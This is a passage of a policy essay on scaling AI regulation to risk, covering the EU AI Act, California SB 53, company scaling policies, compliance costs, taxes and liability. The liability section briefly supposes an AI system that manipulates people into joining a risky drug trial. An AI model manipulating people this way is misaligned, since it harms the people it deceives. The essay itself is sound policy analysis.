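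A better rule would count both kinds of harm, and the law may already do so in places. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the AI Act bans software that infers workers' emotions but allows it for medical reasons, which suggests that legislators did weigh the purpose. The Commission's original proposal was stricter about reducing risk. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) says the proposal's standard left no room for considering cost, and supports amendments that would have let developers stop reducing risk at a reasonable point. Public funding could also help. Patients gain most from a good diagnostic program, so a government could fairly fund the tests, and a small company with a useful program wouldn't have to abandon it.

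### Developers that are already careful

The companies with the heaviest duties may also have the largest safety teams. If a developer has halved the frontier model's expected harm four times, from $200 million to $12.5 million, it seems unfair to treat that developer like a rival that has done nothing. Black and Baldwin distinguish an activity's inherent risk from the "net" risk that remains after good management. A law based only on inherent risk doesn't account for what a developer has achieved, and money spent on supervising that developer would prevent little harm.

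Every environmental agency that Black and Baldwin surveyed in Britain and Ireland treated well-managed sites more flexibly. Officials told the researchers that these sites were less likely to break their permits and found problems earlier. An AI regulator could likewise inspect a developer with a good record less often.

Relaxing the duty to have safeguards in the same way would be a mistake. The low net risk depends on the safeguards. A developer that no longer had to keep them might let them lapse, through a change of managers or complacency, and the original risk would return. A duty to have safeguards also costs a careful developer very little. In the example, the careful company has already spent $40 million, so the law adds only the cost of proving it, while the careless rival has to spend the $40 million. The duty also protects the careful developer from a competitor that saves money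 by ignoring safety.

Good intentions aren't proof of safety, either. The developers of the program for allocating medical care had worried about bias and still chose a biased measure. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 had worked well in a military aircraft. But the MAX-8 version differed in ways pilots didn't know about, and fatal crashes followed. Kroll and colleagues attribute the first failure to poor perception of risk and the second to business pressure. A careful AI developer should be able to earn fewer inspections by presenting evidence of safety, but its reputation should count for less than that evidence.

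### Bans, and duties for everyone

Some critics think that certain uses of AI are wrong however much their developers spend on safety. In a statement on the draft AI Act published by Amnesty International (2021), civil society groups asked legislators to prohibit emotion recognition and the use of biometric data to categorise people in public spaces. Access Now and 61 other organisations had already called for "red lines", arguing that safeguards can't fix a system that inherently undermines human dignity. These critics reject the fairness argument's premise that a developer can make up for creating a risk by paying to reduce it.

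Defenders can reply that a ban is the heaviest obligation. The AI Act forbids some practices, puts mandatory requirements on others and leaves most alone, so its obligations rise with risk up to prohibition. Economics can also justify a ban if a system's harm and safety spending together would outweigh its benefits, even at the best level of spending.

The two views lead to different conclusions when a safer version of a banned system appears. Suppose a developer finds a way to identify faces in a crowd that almost never makes a mistake and can't leak the data. Someone who supported the ban because of errors and leaks should now be willing to lift it, but someone who thinks people should be able to walk through a town without the police identifying them will want to keep it, and may even find the accurate system worse. A scale of risk can't settle that dispute, so legislators have to decide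 which uses to forbid on principle before they grade the rest by risk.

Other duties, most obviously reporting serious incidents, arguably belong to every developer, including the makers of low-risk systems. A regulator that hears only from the developers of dangerous systems won't learn when it has wrongly classed a system as low-risk, and it may miss many small harms that are building up. Black and Baldwin found that environmental regulators spotted changes in risk mainly through inspections and regular reports, and low-risk systems will get few inspections.

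Exempting harmless systems from every obligation would therefore weaken the law that the feasibility argument is meant to protect. But a reporting duty hardly conflicts with the argument's main concern, because its burden rises automatically with harm. The maker of a spam filter that has caused no serious incidents has nothing to report. Legislators would still need to set the threshold for a reportable incident carefully. If every misplaced email counted, small companies would spend their time on forms and the regulator would struggle to find the reports that mattered.

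### Four hard cases

If a cheap chatbot does an average of $1 of harm a year to each of its 300 million users, it does more total harm than the frontier model in the example, even though it seems harmless in any one conversation. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) imagine someone who keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over many weeks the answers could make other explanations harder to consider. They present this as a possibility to investigate, and also cite research in which people felt less lonely after using AI companions.

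An average can also hide the people who are harmed most. Suppose 1 percent of the users lose $200 a year each and the rest gain $3. The chatbot does more good than harm overall, but three million people lose a total of $600 million a year. Studies of teenagers have similarly found that well-being rises with social media use for some and falls for others.

All three arguments favour heavy duties here. A $30 million study of long-term effects would cost ten cents a user, the company profits from each user, and the regulator has to deal with only one company. The duty should still fit the danger: checking individual answers would miss a harm that develops over months, so the first obligation should be to find out whether the harm exists. Li and colleagues recommend safeguards only for mechanisms that the evidence supports. The same chatbot with 3,000 users wouldn't justify the study, even if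 it treated each user the same way.

A dangerous model that its developer uses only internally is nearly the reverse. It has no customers, so a law whose duties begin when a product goes on sale wouldn't apply to it. But thieves could steal the model, an employee could misuse it, or the model could harm outsiders if it had internet access. The developer also profits from it, for example by using it to speed up research. So the arguments from efficiency and fairness apply in full, although the developer needs strong security and close monitoring of what the model does far more than software that screens the public's requests. Feasibility is the weak point, since outsiders may not know that the model exists. A duty to tell the regulator about it would have to come before any of the others.

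When a developer publishes the weights of a model, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download the model and change it. The developer can't charge these later users, monitor them or take the model back, and some of them will remove its safeguards. People who misuse the model bear much of the responsibility for the resulting harm, but they may be impossible to find. The fairness argument also depends on the developer making a profit, and a university that gives a model away doesn't make one.

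Charging the developer for all the harm instead could deter releases that do far more good than harm. Suppose a published model brings other people benefits of $500 million, earns its developer $5 million and does $50 million of expected harm. A developer that had to pay $50 million to earn $5 million would keep the model to itself. A company that sells access can recover some of the benefit through its prices, so the same charge would deter it less. For published models, it makes more sense to impose the obligations before release, while the developer can still change its mind. Spending on safeguards that users can remove in minutes does little good. Testing what the model can do without them is much more useful, because the developer can use the results to decide whether to publish it at all.

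The last case is a system with a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. Its expected harm is $10 million a year, a twentieth of the frontier model's, so a rule based on expected harm would require less of its developer. Gasiola and colleagues call this a blind spot of such rules. They think the AI Act implies a "severity-first" approach, in which the regulator considers how severe the harm could be before how likely it is. The EU's precautionary principle also supports this approach, since it allows preventive measures while the science is still uncertain.

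Caution can go too far, because someone with enough imagination can connect almost any system to a disaster. Coglianese's efficient regulator would leave out some very large hazards because they are so unlikely or so expensive to control. But very low probability estimates deserve suspicion. Kroll and colleagues describe how organisations multiply the small failure rates of separate parts and then ignore the risk because the result is tiny. (They also reject talk of existential risk from hypothetical future AI, which they think distracts from real systems.) Suppose the one-in-a-million estimate comes from multiplying the failure rates of three safeguards that each fail 1 percent of the time. That is correct only if the failures are independent. If a rushed release disables all three once in a thousand years, the yearly probability is about one in a thousand and the expected harm is $10 billion,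 fifty times the frontier model's. So even a regulator that considered only expected harm should make the developer show that no single mistake could disable all three safeguards.

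## How laws and companies sort systems by risk

Regulators need some reason to think a system is dangerous before they can question its developer closely about safeguards. Nobody can observe a system's expected harm directly, so laws and company policies rely on triggers, which are measurable facts that stand in for risk and determine which duties apply. Common triggers are the system's intended use, the amount of computation used to train it, the developer's revenue, and the model's performance in tests of dangerous abilities.

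SB 53, California's law on frontier models, requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The department must consider whether a developer can know before training that the law will apply, how simple it is to determine whether it applies, and whether outsiders can check the answer. A definition that does well on all of these can still put systems in the wrong risk tier.

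| Trigger | What it measures | Cost of applying it | Systems it places too high | Systems it places too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The job the provider has in mind | Legal analysis of each system | Harmless tools in a sensitive field | Systems that people use in ways nobody listed |
| Training compute | Operations used in training | Very little | Large models with modest abilities | Small models trained by better methods |
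| Revenue | The developer's size | Very little | A rich company's milder models | A well-funded start-up's dangerous model |
| Tested capability | What the model does when experts test it | Expert work on each new model | Models that do well in tests but help little in practice | Models whose abilities the testers fail to bring out |

### Intended use

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI and classes a longer list as high-risk, including hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. A system is also high-risk if it has a safety role in a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data, document how it works, arrange for human oversight, and show before selling it that it meets the requirements. Providers of systems that chat with people or generate content mainly have to disclose that AI is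 involved. For other systems, such as the spam filter in the earlier example, the Act requires little beyond supporting the staff's understanding of AI, a general duty that survived the changes of 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026).

Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) note in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* that a program that screens CVs is a standard high-risk case. But any list of sensitive fields will also include harmless programs, such as software that tidies the layout of CVs, which is part of hiring but can hardly affect who gets a job. The Act therefore lets a provider take a listed system out of the high-risk class if it judges that the system poses no significant risk. This exception doesn't apply to systems that profile people, so the CV screener would normally remain high-risk.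 Gasiola and colleagues warn that leaving such judgements to providers invites "risk hacking", in which providers choose a way of measuring risk that gives them a lower class. Levy and Perl (2026) report in *Bounding the Black Box* that the legal scholar Sandra Wachter has blamed industry lobbying for the breadth of the exception.

The opposite mistake happens because the lowest tier covers whatever the other tiers leave out, so a use that legislators didn't foresee starts there. The Commission can add uses to the list, but only after finding them at least as risky as those already on it. For example, the provider of the cheap chatbot in the last section would probably have to do little more than tell its users that they were talking to a machine.

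Applying this trigger also takes legal knowledge that small companies often lack. Many turn to free online tools, one of which had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. Tao and colleagues examined 12 of these tools and collected 48 reports from eight of them. The reports usually gave a risk level but often didn't establish whether the user was the system's provider or its deployer, even though the user's duties depend on this. Their advice tended to restate the law without specifying who should do what, so a developer could easily learn the right risk level and still not know what to do about it.

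### Training compute

A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so the AI Act has separate rules for these models, which have applied since 2 August 2025. Every provider must document its model and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

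SB 53 draws its line at $10^{26}$ operations, ten times as high. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter for each token of training text. A model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would thus need about

$$6 \times (2 \times 10^{11}) \times (2 \times 10^{13}) = 2.4 \times 10^{25}$$

operations, enough for the EU's heavier duties but not for California's. SB 53 also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful one. If the developer spent four times as much compute on that as on the original run, the total would be $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ and the model would be over California's line too.

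Compute does well on California's criteria. A developer plans its computing budget before training, the total is easy to calculate, and a cloud provider can see roughly how much a customer has used. But compute is an input, and its relation to danger changes over time. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability each year to a third of the previous year's level. A dangerous ability that took $10^{26}$ operations in 2026 would take about $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ in 2028. By 2029 it would take about $3.7 \times 10^{24}$, which is below both thresholds. Lowering the thresholds would help, but it would also bring in weaker models that were trained less efficiently.

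California's legislature acknowledged part of this problem in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need further legislation. The law also covers only models with broad training data and general abilities, so a model trained purely on genetic sequences falls outside it at any size, even if it could help someone design a virus. The law's count of computation leaves out what a model uses to answer questions, although a reasoning model often does better when it works for longer.

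### Developer revenue

California uses compute and revenue to make two tiers. A company that has trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold is a "frontier developer". It must publish a short report with each new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A large developer must also publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise the results for each model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. The law therefore covers a dangerous model with no customers, one of the hard cases in the last section, if a large frontier developer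 owns it.

Revenue is easy to check because companies already keep accounts, but it indicates only what a company can afford. Two developers could have identical models, even though one sells $600 million of services a year and the other is a start-up that has raised $5 billion from investors and sells almost nothing. Only the first would have to publish a framework. If the start-up's sales rose to $2 billion in 2027, it would become a large developer in 2028, perhaps a year or more after it trained the model. The legislature sensibly wanted to spare smaller companies "behind the frontier", but the revenue test also spares this start-up, which is at the frontier.

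New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow much the same pattern. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, since frontier developers operate in all three states. The laws differ mainly in how the state learns what a developer has done. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

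SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This excludes harm that a chatbot does slowly to millions of users. Utah's HB 286 came closer to covering such harm. It used the same compute and revenue triggers as SB 53, but it would also have required large developers to have a child protection plan for any chatbot with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach. The number of users is a better guide to accumulated harm than the amount of compute. The bill died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its sponsor plans to try again.

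All these state laws regulate disclosure more than care. SB 53 states the hope that developers will take due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but it requires them only to write a plan, follow it and report on it. Large developers decide for themselves which abilities are dangerous and what to do about them.

### Tested capability

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tie precautions to what a model can do. Anthropic introduced its policy in 2023 with a series of safety levels. A model that could substantially help someone with basic technical training to make a biological or chemical weapon needs tighter security and stronger safeguards against misuse. In May 2025 the company applied these to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that point. Version 3 of the policy took effect in February 2026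 and relies more on published risk reports. (It also dropped an earlier pledge to pause.)

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes, so OpenAI must have safeguards while still developing it. The limits on who may use GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities are a similar kind of precaution.

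Testing measures a system's danger more directly than compute or revenue does, but it costs more, and the precautions that follow can cost far more than the testing. In a reply to a critic, reproduced on the blog thezvi, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei writes that the company had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards. He thinks this gave up a significant part of a lead of several months. He also says that Anthropic's filters for biological weapons block enough legitimate work for competitors to advertise their models as more permissive. Amodei was defending his company's record, so he had a reason to stress these losses.

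Tests can easily understate a danger. A model may fail because the testers asked badly, and Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes of wording moved leading models between refusing harmful requests and complying with them 5 to 20 percent of the time. Rare failures are harder still. If a system passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, the highest failure rate $p$ that remains plausible at 95 percent confidence satisfies

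$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{or roughly} \quad p = \frac{3}{n}.$$

Showing that a system fails less than once in a million uses would take about three million tests without a failure. Aviation standards limit flight control failures to one in a billion hours, a rate nobody could demonstrate with such tests.

Levy and Perl propose that an authority first set an acceptable failure probability and the conditions it applies to. A statistical tool would then make small random changes to the system's inputs, measure how its confidence in wrong answers varies, and estimate how often the system would fail. On some networks small enough for an exact calculation, the estimates were within 1 percent of the true figure. Those networks had only about 300 neurons, though, and the method assumes that the confidence scores follow a bell curve, if necessary after a transformation. It also ignores deliberate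 attacks, so it is more suitable for a car's braking system, Levy and Perl's own case study, than for deciding whether a chatbot would help a terrorist. Levy and Perl complain that no major framework puts a number on acceptable risk, and this is true of all the laws discussed here.

Another weakness of a company's own policy is that the company sets the thresholds, runs the tests and can rewrite the rules. Nathan Calvin, the critic Amodei replied to, objects that Anthropic has also written a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that contains nothing binding about models it uses internally. Amodei defends the framework as necessary for flexibility. SB 53 requires large developers to follow whatever framework they publish, so a cautious lawyer would probably advise them to promise less in that framework than in a voluntary policy.

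### Whether risk belongs to the model or its use

SB 53 had a stricter predecessor, SB 1047. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), SB 1047 would have required safety protocols before training, a means of shutting models down, and outside audits, and would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, objecting that it applied to the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in a risky setting, and that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous.

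Many people in the industry make a broader version of this argument, that only the uses of a model carry risk. The same model can correct spelling in one product and help run a power station in another. Its developer can't foresee every product that others will build on it, and duties on the model raise the price of the spelling checker too. They conclude that it would be better to regulate power stations than the model.

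This argument is convincing for harms that depend on the setting. Suppose 2,000 companies build products on one model, and some of those products screen job applicants. Whether a screening product treats older people unfairly depends on the employer's criteria and on how recruiters use the scores. The model's developer never sees either, so only the product's provider or the employer can test for unfairness properly.

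The argument is much weaker for a dangerous ability that every product inherits. If the model readily explains how to make a nerve agent, each of the 2,000 companies would have to find the problem and block it. At $50,000 each, that would cost $100 million, while the developer might fix the model once for $5 million. An attacker would also need only one company that blocked it badly. People who want a nerve agent won't declare their intended use. Rules for products also don't cover a model that its developer uses only internally.

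It is reasonable to give each duty to whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, which requires both kinds of rule. The AI Act broadly does this. The developer of a general-purpose model is responsible for the model's abilities, and the provider of a hiring program built on it is responsible for the program. Safeguards still hinder some harmless uses, as when Anthropic's filters block biologists' work, but this is a reason to make them more precise and doesn't show that they belong elsewhere.

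The dispute has practical consequences in the United States. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft law that would have let states regulate how people use AI but barred them for three years from regulating how companies build it. Critics replied that how companies build AI matters most for safety, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Colorado passed a broad use-based AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026 with one based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements.

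### Duties and dates

The EU changed its timetable in July 2026 with an amendment known as the AI Omnibus. The following table gives the dates as of early December 2026.

| Law or policy | Trigger | Main added duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned practices | Listed uses | No sale or use | February 2025; new bans on 2 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act, transparency | Chatbots and systems that generate content | Disclosing AI and marking its output | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking by older systems |
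| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Hiring, credit, education and others | Risk management, documentation, human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk products | AI in regulated products | The same | 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | General abilities | Documentation, summary of training data | 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Over $10^{25}$ operations, or designation | Tests, risk reduction, incident reports, security | 2 August 2025 |
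| California SB 53 | Over $10^{26}$ operations | Short report per model, incident reports | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 53, large developers | The same, and revenue over $500 million | Safety framework, risk summaries | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much as in California | Similar, with faster incident reports | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much as in California | Similar, with yearly independent audits | 1 January 2027; framework and audits on 1 January 2028 |
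| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Tested capability | Stronger safeguards and security, risk reports | Version 3: February 2026 |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Tested capability | Safeguards before release, or during development | Version described here: April 2025 |

The high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026 for the listed uses. The EU postponed them because the technical standards that set out how providers should comply weren't ready. Some recent papers still give the old date. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) say in *LAAF* that the high-risk duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The Omnibus also added prohibitions on systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent and systems that produce child sexual abuse material, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Marking AI-generated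 content has a separate deadline, and providers of older systems get four extra months to meet it, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

For now, the EU's risk scale has a gap in the middle. Its bans and rules for frontier models apply, but its high-risk duties won't cover the applicant screener for another year. Until then, the people it rejects will have to rely on older laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection.

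### Federal bills in the United States

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, described states on 2 December as moving ahead without one. The main dispute is over pre-emption, the power of federal law to override state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the attempts so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband funding. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's where they conflict. None of these was a statute,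 as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out, and the state laws remain in place.

Obernolte and Trahan followed their June draft with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. It covers developers that train models using more than $10^{26}$ operations, the same threshold as California's. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which would remove much of what California, New York and Illinois have just enacted.

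In November, Democrats won majorities in both houses of the Congress that meets in January. Trahan then published an outline of a revised bill that would make federal law a minimum and let more protective state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the end of the month she hadn't released the full text and Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes. The new version would reportedly add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. That would be a new kind of trigger, based on how a company uses its models internally.

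Laws that sort AI systems by risk can differ on what counts as a risk. A draft law by the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn uses the EU's phrase "high-risk", but it would require providers of such systems to undergo audits for discrimination by viewpoint or political affiliation, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*.

### What compliance costs

The best-known estimates date from 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal. In a study for the European Commission, the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies estimated how long each required task would take and multiplied the time by wages. For an AI system worth €170,000, meeting the high-risk requirements would cost about €29,000, or 17 percent of the system's value. The Commission's own estimate, in its proposal, was €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The estimates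 differ partly because companies might do some of the required work even without the law. The think tank's researchers later explained that their 17 percent was for a company that did none of it already. For minimal-risk systems, the cost would be close to nothing.

The largest cost, separate from any one AI system, was the quality management system that a high-risk provider needs. This is a set of internal procedures for keeping its products in line with the rules. A provider starting from nothing would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. The next table applies the higher figure to two imaginary companies.

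| | Small firm: revenue €2 million, one high-risk system | Large firm: revenue €2 billion, 50 high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up quality management, once | €330,000 (16.5% of a year's revenue) | €330,000 (0.02%) |
| Maintaining it, each year | €71,400 (3.6%) | €71,400 (0.004%) |
| Work on the systems themselves | €29,000 (1.5%) | €1.45 million (0.07%) |

The fixed cost is over 11 times what the small firm spends on its one system, but less than a quarter of what the large firm spends on its 50. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, used the same study to argue that a company with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 and lose 40 percent of its profit. Nearly all of the €400,000 is for quality management at the highest price. A medical device maker that already has such procedures would pay much less, while a large firm would presumably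 need more elaborate quality management than a small one. The final Act also allows providers to fit their procedures to their size.

These figures are of limited use now because legislators changed the proposal considerably, and no one can compare the estimates with actual costs until the duties apply. In 2025 the Commission said its wider package of digital reforms, which included the Omnibus, would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. But that total also covers changes to other digital rules, so it doesn't show what a high-risk system costs.

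Official estimates for the American laws cover the government's costs. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses reports that California's Justice Department expected to spend $1.1 million in SB 53's first year and $2 million a year after that, mostly for eight staff. The bill's supporters said it would not burden smaller companies and would demand little of large ones compared with what they already did voluntarily. That is plausible for a law about publishing plans and reports, but the supporters had an interest in saying so. Illinois's audits will add a new cost for developers.

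Opponents cite a much larger figure. In November 2025, the chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, and it gives very little information about what any developer pays to comply.

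CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, also argues that differing state rules burden small businesses most. That may be true of state laws on hiring software or children's privacy, which can apply to companies of any size. The frontier laws mostly avoid this problem because their large-developer duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. If those duties cost $5 million a year, a company just over the threshold would pay 1 percent of its revenue, while Anthropic, at its rate of sales in early 2026, would pay about 0.015 percent.

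## Taxes, liability, insurance and approval

A developer that spends $5 million a year complying with a frontier law spends it whether or not its models are dangerous. Governments could use other tools to tie the cost more closely to risk: taxing the harm a system is likely to do, making its developer pay for the harm it actually does, requiring insurance against that harm, or withholding approval until tests show the system is safe enough. Each tool relies on someone's estimate of the risk, and much of the disagreement between the tools' supporters is about whose estimate to trust.

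### A tax on expected harm

Suppose a system has a 1 percent chance each year of doing $100 billion of harm to outsiders, and its developer could halve that chance by spending $100 million a year on safety. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, and the safety work would prevent half of it. If the government charges a yearly tax equal to the expected harm, the work saves the developer $500 million in tax, or $400 million after paying for the work. The developer then has a good reason to do it even if no law requires it. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed charging for costs that fall on outsiders. The developer pays before any disaster happens, so the tax can influence a company that could never pay $100 billion afterwards.

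However, the tax office needs a figure for the risk, and nobody has measured it for a system like this. An official who put the chance at 0.1 percent would charge $100 million a year. Halving the risk would then save the developer only $50 million, so the developer would skip safety work worth five times its cost. An official who put the chance at 5 percent would charge $5 billion, which might close a company whose product was worth keeping. The official also has to notice the safety work and agree that it halves the risk, because a tax that stays the same whatever the developer does gives it no reason to be careful. A government can measure a factory's emissions, but the closest equivalent for AI is testing for dangerous abilities, which shows what a model can do but gives little indication of how often a disaster would follow.

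Chips are much easier to count. The tax on AI chips that Jones suggested, which the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) also reports, could fund safety research. At 10 percent, it would raise about $4 billion a year from Anthropic alone, almost six times the value of the compute the company seems to use for its own safety research.

A chip tax is a poor way to make developers more careful. A developer pays the same tax on a chip that trains a dangerous model as on one that tests safeguards, and a hospital that uses chips to read scans pays it too. A developer that halved the chance of a disaster would owe no less tax, and would owe more if the safety work needed extra compute.

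In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Albrecht also objects that a corrective tax should equal the harm that one more unit of an activity does to outsiders, and using more compute may do outsiders good. For example, companies that buy large numbers of chips help the industry learn to make them more cheaply, which lowers prices for later buyers. Albrecht therefore raises the possibility that governments should subsidise compute. This is a good argument against a chip tax as a charge for harm, at least until someone shows that the average chip does more harm than good. It matters less for Jones's purpose, because the benefit there comes from the research the tax pays for. A government could fund the same research from income tax, so the choice would depend on which tax does less damage and on whether the industry that creates the risk ought to pay.

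### Liability when the developer cannot pay

Under liability, a court waits until harm has happened, works out who caused it and how much the victims lost, and orders whoever caused it to pay. No official has to estimate the risk in advance. A developer that expects this will estimate the risk itself and take precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent. The main attraction of liability is that the developer probably knows its own system better than any official does.

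Liability rules differ in what victims must prove. Under a negligence rule, such as the Hand formula, they must show that the developer left out a precaution it should have taken. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has published a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims wouldn't need to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. According to the bill, frontier developers routinely use contracts to shift liability to companies that build products on their models, although those companies have little ability to test the models or make them safer. Under strict liability, the court doesn't have to judge the developer's safety work, but someone still has to trace the harm to the model.

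Under either rule, a company can't lose more than it has. If the developer in the example has assets of $1 billion, that is the most a disaster can cost it. Lowering the chance of disaster from 1 to 0.5 percent is worth $500 million to society but only 0.5 percent of $1 billion, or $5 million, to the developer. The work costs $100 million, so the developer won't do it. Such a company is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay for all the harm it might cause. According to Lawfare, the company then takes too little care and its victims aren't fully compensated. In this example, they would receive one cent for every dollar they lost.

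Liability therefore stops rising with risk once the possible harm exceeds the developer's assets. A 1 percent chance of a $1 trillion disaster would give this developer no more reason to be careful than a 1 percent chance of a $100 billion one. The developer would also gain nothing from reducing the damage from $100 billion to $50 billion if the probability stayed the same, since either disaster would bankrupt it.

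A richer developer, with more than $20 billion to lose, would find the $100 million of safety work worthwhile. But much of an AI company's value depends on the profits investors expect it to make, and the disaster that led to the claims could also destroy those expectations. Lawfare notes that Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage and argues that probably no AI company could cover a catastrophe of that size by itself. This may be too pessimistic about Google, which has other large businesses, but it is plausible for a company that sells only AI.

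One proposed remedy is to make the whole industry responsible for what a single company can't pay. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) presents a version based on the associations that protect American policyholders when an insurer fails. If the developer's rivals had to cover the remaining $99 billion, halving its risk would be worth $495 million a year to them together. They would have a strong reason to watch it and press it to improve, or even to pay for the safety work themselves. But the developer would still lose only $1 billion, so the scheme depends on whether rivals can learn what it is doing and make it change. Careful companies would also have to pay for the failures of a careless one.

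A court could also punish near misses. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* imagines an AI system that has trouble recruiting patients honestly for a risky drug trial and manipulates people into taking part. If the case showed that the system could easily have caused a far worse disaster, the court would award punitive damages for that risk on top of compensation for the actual harm. Suppose near misses are 20 times as common as disasters, and each one costs the developer in the example its whole $1 billion. Halving the chance of both would then be worth just over $100 million to the developer, barely enough to justify the safety work. With only five near misses to each disaster, the work would cost more than it was worth. The court would also have to estimate how likely the worse outcome had been, which is as hard for a judge as for a tax official.

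Liability can do more about ordinary accidents. Chen and Hua, in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, model products that share control with their users, such as self-driving vehicles. They find that making producers pay more than the harm caused can be good for society, because it discourages them from giving the AI too much autonomy. This can be true even if the higher payments reduce research and development. A carmaker that owed $1.3 million for every $1 million of harm might design its cars to hand control back to the driver more often in heavy snow.

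The result is different for extreme risks, where the possible harm is so large that full liability is impractical. In the *Economic Journal* version of the paper, Chen and Hua conclude that liability can't achieve full efficiency when the research needed is specific to the extreme risk, and that regulation limiting the risk can do better. The reason is probably similar to the judgment-proof problem. A higher charge for ordinary crashes rewards research that prevents them, but it gives the carmaker little reason to look for a flaw that could disable every car in the country at once. A Lawfare article similarly gives tort law, the law of compensation for harm, a useful but secondary role for frontier AI, and concludes that we should probably prefer regulation if forced to choose.

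### When developers and regulators disagree

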